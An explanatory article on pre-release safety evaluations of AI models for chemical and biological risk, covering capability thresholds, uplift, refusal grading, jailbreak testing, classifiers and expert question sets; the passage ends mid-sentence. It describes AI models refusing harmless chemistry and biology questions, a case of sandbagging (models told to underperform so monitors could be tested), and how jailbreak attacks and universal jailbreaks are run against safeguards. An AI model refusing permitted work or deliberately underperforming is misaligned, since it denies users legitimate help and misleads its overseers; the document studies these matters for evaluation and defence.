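# Safety evaluations before AI model release: what they test for in chemistry and biology

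## What labs test before release, and against which thresholds

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether it would agree to. The models are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. They answer questions about laboratory science, and the newer ones also search the web, write code and operate other software for their users. This help is useful both to a student who wants to know why an experiment failed and to a person trying to make a weapon, and there is no clear boundary between the two kinds of request. Developers have therefore set levels of capability at which they commit to extra protection, and they test new models against those levels.

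Most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests at release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company publishes a card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report covering all its models. Google DeepMind has issued a comparable report on Gemini 3 Pro. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a rulebook for severe risks, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of testing, the capability results and its reasoning for deploying a model, though it may redact or summarise them. A card is a company's account of its own product, and Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its most capable public model, on three dates in the month the card appeared,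 once to correct health scores after a misconfigured test.

### Three separate questions

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not it would agree to do it for a user. A refusal evaluation tests whether a model declines a harmful request or safely limits its answer. System-level safeguards are protections outside the model, such as classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring and account bans. News reports often group all three under "safety testing", but a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

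For example, suppose a chess club gives members a chatbot for study but forbids advice on games in progress. A capability test checks whether the chatbot can find a strong move, a refusal test checks whether it declines when a member asks for one mid-game, and a safeguards test checks whether the club's software recognises a live position and withholds the answer or suspends the member. A chatbot that plays badly and answers everyone fails the refusal test but does little damage, because its advice is worthless. A grandmaster-strength chatbot that declines nine requests in ten does well on refusal but still decides games when it answers the tenth, unless the club's software catches it. If the club judged playing strength by the moves the chatbot gave, it would mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

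Refusals can distort the results of biology tests. On some of OpenAI's tests, Astra declined to answer notably more often than earlier models, so its raw scores understated what it knew. OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as a correct answer and reports the result as an upper bound. Labs can also test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

OpenAI tests Astra's refusals, including its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse), with the system-level safeguards switched off. The scores therefore cover the model alone, while a user of the finished product would also have to get past the classifiers. Anthropic uses "safeguards" more broadly. It describes its helpful-only version as lacking "any safeguards", so in its cards the word also covers trained refusals.

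### Uplift: compared with what, and for whom

All the thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as the internet. If a person completes a task with probability *p*₁ with the model and *p*₀ without it, one simple measure of uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Suppose 40 of 100 beginners brew a drinkable beer using books and websites, and 45 of a similar 100 do so when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is five percentage points, regardless of how expert the chatbot sounds. Textbooks and journals already contain a lot of dangerous biology, so a model that only recites them gives an attacker little uplift.

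The choice of baseline can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI compares its models with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar baseline, a world without generative AI. If a developer compared each model only with the best one already on the market, every release could look like a small step and none would ever cross a threshold. OpenAI faced this problem in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reasoned that each recent gain might look minor by itself, while the gains together could carry a model over the threshold.

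The baseline for capability is fixed, but rival models can affect the standard for release. Once one of its models has reached a capability level, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do, and how well protected they are, when it judges the risk of release. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer has released a system of High or Critical capability without comparable ones. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its own protection stays stronger than the rival's.

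Uplift also depends on who receives it, since an explanation that saves a beginner a month may not save a specialist any time. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that novices get stuck in the lab because they lack troubleshooting experience and tacit knowledge (practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down). For experts, it lists other bottlenecks, including generating creative ideas and designing novel pathogens. OpenAI therefore tests whether a model could help novices by asking the model about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and whether it could help experts by giving it tasks in biological prediction and design.

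Helping novices increases the number of people who could use a known weapon, and OpenAI expects this to make attacks more likely and more frequent. Helping experts could create an unprecedented threat with few defences and possibly millions of deaths.

In these thresholds, a "novice" has some technical background. OpenAI's definition covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example. Fortune (2025), by contrast, described novice uplift as help for people with limited scientific knowledge. A model could cross either company's threshold even if it couldn't enable a complete layperson to make a weapon.

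### The published thresholds

The table lists the levels as the three companies define them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels cover chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
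| OpenAI: Critical | An expert; or no one, if the model itself controls tools and equipment | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat; or completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | No baseline in the definition |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help in making or obtaining, and deploying, non-novel weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No baseline in the definition |
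| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying novel weapons from end to end, with the model in place of scarce human expertise | Recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 (its "critical capability level") | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale in reference scenarios | No generative AI |
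| Google DeepMind: CBRN tracked capability level | Actors with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 describe much the same person and much the same weapon, though CB-1 covers deploying the weapon as well as creating it, and High covers only creating it. The upper thresholds, Critical and CB-2, differ more. A model that could carry out the whole synthesis of a known, regulated biological agent through laboratory equipment, without human help, would reach Critical. It would not necessarily reach CB-2, which depends on whether the model can replace the rare specialist who can develop something new, so "not Critical" and "not CB-2" are different findings.

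Google DeepMind defines its levels by harm and has no separate level for novel weapons. Defining levels this way is closer to what the public cares about but makes them harder to test, because expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company calls its harm estimates highly uncertain because of a lack of historical and empirical data.

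In all three frameworks, the companies use judgement as well as test scores to decide whether a model has reached a level, because they treat the scores as indirect evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as having passed CB-1 but finds that it does not reach CB-2. OpenAI rates Astra as High in biology and chemistry. Press reports that call Astra a "Critical" model refer to cybersecurity, which OpenAI rates separately.

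Before OpenAI externally deploys a model that reaches its High level, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it must also have these safeguards during development, and it says it will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. For CB-1 models, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers, access controls, a bounty for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model at its critical level, which is a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

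Chemistry gets much less testing than the names of these levels suggest. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. A finding of "High in biological and chemical capability" therefore appears to be mostly about biology. For Opus 5, Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming (testing in which people or models deliberately try to obtain harmful output) on chemical weapons. It relies on monitoring and on classifiers that block the most serious chemical weapons content.

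### From GPT-4 to ChatGPT agent

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to outside experts, including specialists in biological risk, who probed the model for harmful output. OpenAI had not published a threshold for judging their findings. That December it issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as one category and graded them low, medium, high or critical. The second version, published in April 2025, dropped the "low" and "medium" grades because they had played no part in the company's work, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list. OpenAI wrote then that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. Two months later, Fortune reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems,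 expected some successors to its o3 model to reach High. ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and run code for its user, was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in this domain, on 17 July 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution because earlier models had already been close to being able to do so.

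In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, after Astra had neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The September card for Astra still uses High and Critical in biology and chemistry, but the rewrite may change the wording in the table.

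### The order of testing

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Testing for dangerous capabilities can begin well before release. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. In its chemical and biological evaluations of Opus 5, it also tested a helpful-only version and reported the highest score from any snapshot. OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

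Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt small, low-risk releases to trusted testers. For later versions, it checks whether capability has risen materially and repeats the full assessment only if the rise could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

Developers test a model's capabilities first, because the results determine how much protection they must then show. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. The testers are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, so they use the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, because better techniques may appear after release. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders,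 which can decide whether the model has reached a capability level or ask for what OpenAI calls deep dives (red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or evaluation by outside organisations).

Labs do not run these slower tests for every model. Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials for Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable than an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.

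Labs next gather evidence on refusals and safeguards, which they have to test on something close to the finished product. OpenAI compiles this evidence in a second report, which lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, and how well that protection works. In practice the stages overlap, because OpenAI starts on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold. It expects most launches to reuse protections from earlier launches with little new testing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then recommends for or against deployment, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before release, and the assessment can be reopened based on monitoring afterward.

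## How tests of refusal work

In a refusal evaluation, the developer sends a set of prompts to the model, and a grader checks each answer against a written policy on what the model may say. The score is the share of answers the grader accepts. The prompts, policy, grader and scoring method all involve choices that can change the result, so two companies that each report 99% may have measured quite different things.

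### From prompt to score

Prompts come from several sources. For its biology refusal test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined synthetic prompts kept out of training, prompts from red-teaming, and conversations with real users (production data). Production data contains only what users have already asked for, so when OpenAI tests its misuse classifiers, it adds synthetic examples of behaviour it worries about but has not seen in production.

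The policy defines which answers count as violations. The line is hard to draw in biology, where a textbook explanation may be harmless but a detailed procedure on the same subject may not be. OpenAI trained Astra not to help with high-risk "dual-use" work, which serves both legitimate research and weapons. It also trained in a stricter boundary that OpenAI can switch on in high-risk situations to limit answers to a wider range of dual-use prompts. Life-science organisations that OpenAI has vetted can get a more permissive setting. The same answer can therefore be a violation for one user but not for another, so a refusal score is meaningful only relative to one of these boundaries.

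Reading thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so another language model usually grades them. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, a web page of test results, describes a grader with two metrics. The first, `not_unsafe`, is the share of answers that contain nothing unsafe under OpenAI's policy. The second, `not_overrefuse`, is the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

A chatbot should score well on both safety and helpfulness, so neither score is much use without the other. Suppose a chess club tests its chatbot with 100 requests for help in a live game, which it should refuse, and 100 questions about finished games, which it should answer. A chatbot that replies "I can't discuss chess" every time scores 100% on safety and 0% on helpfulness, and one that answers everything gets the reverse.

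Graders also make mistakes, which matter more as models give fewer unsafe answers. Suppose a model gives 2 unsafe answers in 1,000, and the grader catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. The developer will see about 12 failures, of which about 10 are the grader's errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that human reviewers agreed with a grader on 75% of claims, though that grader checked facts, not safety. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to spot more real errors than the reviewers had.

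A pass-or-fail score also leaves out how bad a failure was. One of the GPT-5 models did significantly worse than its predecessor on a category of sexual content, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and found that they broke the policy only in low-severity ways. Failures in biology vary much more in severity, from a slightly too detailed paragraph to a usable plan, yet a pass-or-fail score counts each as one failure.

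### Why the standard sets stopped being useful

OpenAI's older test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, consisted of requests for content that the company's policies forbid, such as hateful material or advice on crime. By the time of GPT-5, recent models were handling it almost perfectly. If one model passes 996 of 1,000 prompts and the next passes 998, chance could easily account for the difference. OpenAI concluded that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing the evaluation.

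When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks. These are conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, built around cases where OpenAI's existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Like the standard set, they cover several languages, but most run over many turns, so the model has to handle a request that builds up gradually.

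That selection makes the benchmark useful for comparing how models handle difficult cases, but its error rates don't describe ordinary traffic. A model that fails 10% of the Production Benchmarks doesn't give unsafe answers to 10% of users. OpenAI makes this point in the Astra card and adds that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. The safest comparison is between models in the same table. On that basis, OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all its safety evaluations.

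Anthropic tests its Claude models with single requests of two kinds. "Violative" requests break its rules, while "benign" ones touch on sensitive subjects but are harmless. Scores on the violative set are now so high that Anthropic has added harder, experimental versions of both sets.

### From refusal to safe completion

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models either to help fully or to refuse outright, depending on whether its policy allowed the request. OpenAI says this works well against openly malicious prompts but is unreliable when the user's intent is hidden. Because the model has to infer intent from the request, a person who hides a bad purpose well enough gets the full answer, and an honest student whose question sounds alarming is refused.

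GPT-5 was the first family of models OpenAI trained with a method it calls safe completion. The training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy, based on the answer itself rather than the user's presumed motive. When asked a dual-use question in biology, the model can explain the general science and leave out the details that would make the answer usable for harm. A student still gets most of what they need. Lying about one's purpose helps less, because the limit on detail applies to everyone at the same level of access.

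To test whether this works, OpenAI compared the GPT-5 reasoning model with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and ran controlled experiments internally. In both, it found safer answers (especially to dual-use prompts), less severe remaining failures, and much more helpfulness overall. The controlled experiments are better evidence because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, but in both cases OpenAI was testing its own method.

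Safe completion makes grading harder. A refusal is easy to recognise, but to judge a partial answer, the grader has to decide whether its details together provide real help. Partial answers also distort capability scores, just as refusals do. A model that tries to be helpful can also say too much. Anthropic found that in longer conversations about harm reduction, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous, Claude Opus 5's answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

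The names of the metrics have changed along with the training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card still scored the Production Benchmarks with `not_unsafe`. The Astra card uses a "safe completion rate", which counts a response as safe if neither the model's answer nor its actions break the policy. Despite its name, this rate does not measure helpfulness, so a flat refusal passes. Readers still need the over-refusal figures to tell a careful model from an unhelpful one.

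### The price in refused harmless requests

Anthropic's figures show how the two rates have changed from model to model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives the numbers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The numbers for Opus 4.5 come from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's card. Those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Section 8* of an unofficial online summary of the Mythos card.

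| Model | Harmless answers to violative requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the models became safer on violative requests but refused more benign ones. Mythos Preview was less safe on violative requests and refused fewer benign ones. The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than the table suggests, because nearly all of Mythos Preview's drop in safety came from one category, illegal and controlled substances, which Anthropic had just added to the test. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time in that category, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. A general loosening would have shown up in the other categories too. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 kept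 a high rate of harmless answers with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, so a developer can apparently improve either measure without making the other much worse.

Refusal rates on benign requests are so small that measurement error matters. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.08% for Opus 4.1, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to zero or twice as high. Mowshowitz's later comparison lists the same model at 0.13%, which is also the rate in Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning. The later comparison may have used a different mode or set of prompts.

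Mowshowitz considers the violative test saturated and thinks the benign test is the one that now matters. The increase for Opus 4.5 is also the result most relevant to chemistry, because Anthropic found that the model's unnecessary refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A historian writing about the treaty that bans chemical weapons is more likely to be refused than someone asking for a recipe. Mowshowitz thought the rate acceptable because the refusals were confined to sensitive topics. But an average over many topics can hide a much higher rate in one of them. If 5% of the benign prompts were about chemistry and half of the refusals were on those prompts, an overall rate of 0.23% would mean that the model refused 2.3% of harmless chemistry questions.

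### Which scores are about biology or chemistry

Most published refusal scores combine many kinds of harm. The categories OpenAI discusses for GPT-5's Production Benchmarks include hate, harassment, sexual content and illicit advice, and none is specific to biology or chemistry. For GPT-5's jailbreak test, OpenAI used StrongReject, which inserts known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. The GPT-5 reasoning model scored at least 99.5% in each reported category: non-violent crime, violence, sexual content, and a group combining abuse, disinformation and hate. These scores are at most indirect evidence about biological weapons. Anthropic's overall rates also average across many kinds of harm.

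For Astra, OpenAI does report a separate refusal test for biology, which divides the prompts into severe, dual-use and benign.

| Prompts and score | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answers | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe answers | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign: not over-refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the severe prompts and 8.9% of the dual-use prompts. For Astra, these rates fell to 0.2% and 3.0%, but refusals of harmless biology questions rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused far fewer harmless questions than GPT-5.5 Thinking but was a little less safe. Astra does better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on all three measures, so the overall change is an improvement, not just a shift from one kind of error to the other.

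These figures also show why scores pooled across topics can mislead a biologist. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse harmless requests in biology.

Chemistry has no equivalent table. OpenAI's refusal test is for biology, and its fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. The company's classifiers cover both chemical and biological weapons, but there is no separate score for how often Astra itself refuses dangerous chemistry requests.

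### Testing the model against jailbreaks

An ordinary refusal test uses requests as a user might phrase them. OpenAI also runs two kinds of jailbreak test on Astra, again without the classifiers.

The static test uses a fixed list of attacks, which OpenAI had other models write. One of them was GPT-Red, which OpenAI built to attack its own systems. OpenAI then counted how often the target model refused to give unsafe help. Astra resisted 97.3% of the attacks in the "high risk" biology category and 98.2% in the "severe" one, compared with 5.8% and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

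The real improvement is probably much smaller than the jump from about 6% to 97%. OpenAI's attacker models wrote these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. Astra also had an advantage because OpenAI had used some of the same attackers to generate Astra's training data. To check whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attackers too, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each category from an attacker it had kept out of training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The static scores support that claim, but they don't show how large the gap would be against attacks designed for Astra.

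The smaller models released after Astra give a better idea of how much robustness varies within one generation. GPT-6 Sol resisted 85.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the family, resisted 73.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's better scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate. Luna refused 4.2% of the benign biology prompts, about twice Astra's rate.

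In the multi-turn test, the attacker can read the model's replies and change its approach, which is closer to what a determined person would do. OpenAI based these attackers on its internal red-teaming and kept them out of training. The grader judges whether a reply could meaningfully help with the harmful request. OpenAI reports a worst-case score for different attack budgets. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Because the attackers were quite different from those used in training, OpenAI takes the result as promising evidence that the robustness carries over to new attacks.

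### What a small failure rate means over many attempts

The worst-case score falls as the budget grows, and simple arithmetic shows how fast. If a model fails each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it survives *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A failure rate of 0.5% would look excellent in a system card, but it gives an attacker who makes 100 attempts a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^100). That chance is about 5% after 10 attempts, just over 50% after 139, and more than 99% after 1,000.

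Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. If only one attacker in 20 knows a trick that works 10% of the time, and nobody else ever succeeds, the average failure rate is still 0.5%. But over 100 attempts each, the model refuses every attempt from about 95% of attackers and almost never does so for the other 5%. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises as they go. The formula is best read as a warning that a per-prompt score isn't the chance of stopping a person.

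A perfect score has limits of its own. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful prompts and it fails none of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely will often get through 1,000 prompts by luck. To find the highest rate that fits the result, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

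The solution is about 0.003, or 0.3%. For any large number of prompts *N*, it is close to 3 divided by *N*, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. The developer would need to run 3,000 prompts without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, and 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%.

A model that fails on none of 1,000 test prompts may still have a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 26% chance of at least one success. These figures assume that real requests resemble the test prompts. If the developer's prompts are easier to refuse than a real attacker's, the true failure rate could be well above 0.3%, and testing more prompts of the same kind would not reveal it.

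### Testing the safeguards separately

OpenAI's safeguards scan all conversations with Astra in two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower, specially trained model classifies the threat the answer might pose and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns in Astra's internal activity as it writes. If these patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a further check is done.

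If the model fails on 2% of attacks, the classifiers miss 10%, and the two fail independently, only 0.2% of attacks get through. If the disguise that fools the model also fools the classifiers, the classifiers add little protection. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make it less likely that both will fail on the same request.

OpenAI tests the classifiers on borderline and plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the cases. Like the Production Benchmarks, the set is deliberately difficult, so its error rates don't describe daily use. OpenAI found that the slower model performed about as well as the one it used with GPT-5.5.

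Outside testers have also tested the model and its safeguards together. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had tested the previous flagship's capabilities with the biological filters switched off (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). For Astra, it also tested a version with safeguards, using BioTIER, a set of harmful and benign requests. According to OpenAI, this version refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

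Astra did much better on OpenAI's own refusal test, where it answered 97% of dual-use prompts safely without any classifiers. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what the tests count as a pass. SecureBio chose which requests should be refused, and its standard may be stricter than OpenAI's policy. BioTIER counts an answer with nothing of substance as a refusal, but a safe completion that explains some general science could pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also noted that the answers that weren't refusals varied widely in risk, so the 17.1% that Astra didn't refuse are not all dangerous leaks. Both tests show change in the same direction, with more harmful requests stopped but also more harmless ones.

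OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks that defeat the whole system. It worries most about universal ones, which work on many forbidden requests without a redesign, and it thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind. Its automated attackers had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders don't have, and one part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Four private companies also tested the safeguards, and were told at which stage the system had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require it to unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the task well. But the detailed results OpenAI gives are mostly about cybersecurity, where its own searches found new jailbreaks that it then worked to fix.

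In biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. With a 0.5% failure rate and independent attempts, a person who needed 10 successes would make about 2,000 attempts on average. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly seek such help, and can restrict or ban them. If it stopped someone after 20 attempts, the chance of even one success would be about 10%. A universal jailbreak would remove most of this protection, because its user would not have to find a new way past the safeguards at each step and would make fewer failed attempts for monitors to notice.

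## Question sets on hazardous knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

A model that refuses a question may or may not know the answer. To find out what it knows, developers and outside testers give it written questions and compare its score with those of human experts. Question sets are easy to repeat on each new model. OpenAI uses four of them as part of its evidence on whether a model has reached the company's High level in biology and chemistry.

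### From recall to troubleshooting

In 2024, Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions with sections on biology and chemistry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three companies' safety reports and found that Google DeepMind still used both sections to test Gemini 2.5 Pro.

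By September 2026, OpenAI was instead using WMDP to test whether its monitors would detect deliberate underperformance. It told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 of the questions. When the models answered normally, they got 84.8% right, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

High scores were not the only problem with testing recall, since recalled facts give an attacker little uplift and recall is a poor predictor of laboratory skill. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a post about its virology test, argues that exam-style questions don't test the ability to interpret an ambiguous result and decide what to do next. Scientists develop much of that ability through lab meetings and hallway conversations.

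In baking, for example, a recall question might ask what temperature kills yeast. A troubleshooting question would describe a baker who followed a recipe but got a dense, pale loaf, and ask what she should change. Many people can answer only the first question, but a beginner with a failed loaf needs the answer to the second.

OpenAI's tests for the High level all focus on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, where it expects novices to get stuck. SecureBio has moved in the same direction. In *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), its AI team describes a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. A written question can only partly measure this, because it gives the model a clear description of the failure. A beginner in the lab would first have to notice what went wrong and describe it accurately.

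### How experts write the questions and set the baseline

For virology, OpenAI uses SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. According to SecureBio, the set concentrates on methods that could be used for both research and weapons, and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

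This scoring rule makes the test much harder than ordinary multiple choice. Someone who guesses at random has about a 6% chance of full marks on a question with four statements, and about 0.1% with ten. A person with an independent 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would get full marks on only 26% of questions with six statements (0.8^6).

Human scores on the VCT are low for this reason. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. According to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, they could use the internet and answered questions in their own areas of expertise. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as its estimate of the 80th percentile.

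Whether a test shows progress can also depend on its scoring rule. OpenAI first ran an easier version of the VCT in which the model picked a single answer, and its o1 and o3 models both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio tested them on the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. OpenAI had switched to the harder version by the time it released GPT-5.

The research organisation FutureHouse built ProtocolQA by taking common published protocols, introducing serious errors, describing what would happen in the lab as a result, and asking how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, so that a model has to produce the correction instead of recognising it in a list. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience supplied the human baseline.

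OpenAI built its tacit-knowledge set with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The 60 four-option questions cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat. They are meant to be questions that people outside the field could not simply look up. For some, an outsider would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Others are meant to have answers that only someone who has tried the procedure would know.

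For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in relevant fields to write out procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions on each of 52 procedures, introducing a subtle or realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more with PhDs took the test to provide a baseline.

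The table gives OpenAI's results for Astra. The median for ProtocolQA and the 80th percentile for the tacit-knowledge set come from OpenAI's GPT-5 card. The refusal-adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Questions | Human baseline | Indicative threshold | Astra, raw | Astra, refusal-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 36 virologists, mean 22.1% | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
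| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 PhD scientists, median 42% | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | PhD experts, 80th percentile 63% | 80% (experts' consensus) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.44% | 63.46% |

After the adjustment, Astra is above the threshold on three tests and below it on ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA result depends as much on how well the experts did as on how well Astra did. Astra's raw scores on the two short-answer tests are seven points apart, but the expert thresholds are almost 18 points apart. ProtocolQA uses obvious errors in familiar procedures, which experienced scientists are good at catching. Astra performs about as well as the median expert on that test.

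OpenAI's choice of threshold also matters. It uses the 80th percentile of individual experts on three tests, but on the tacit-knowledge set it uses a consensus baseline, which takes the most common expert response to each question as the group's answer. A group usually does better than most of its members because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile here too, the threshold would have been about 63%, and Astra's raw score would have been very close to it.

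The labels are not always consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5 card calls the 54% on ProtocolQA a "consensus" baseline, while the Astra card calls it the 80th percentile. These are different statistics, and without knowing which label is right, a reader cannot tell how strong an expert Astra failed to match.

### Two ways to correct for refusals

SecureBio corrects for refusals differently from OpenAI, by leaving the refused questions out. If a set has *n* questions, and the model answers *c* correctly and refuses *r*, the two adjusted scores are:

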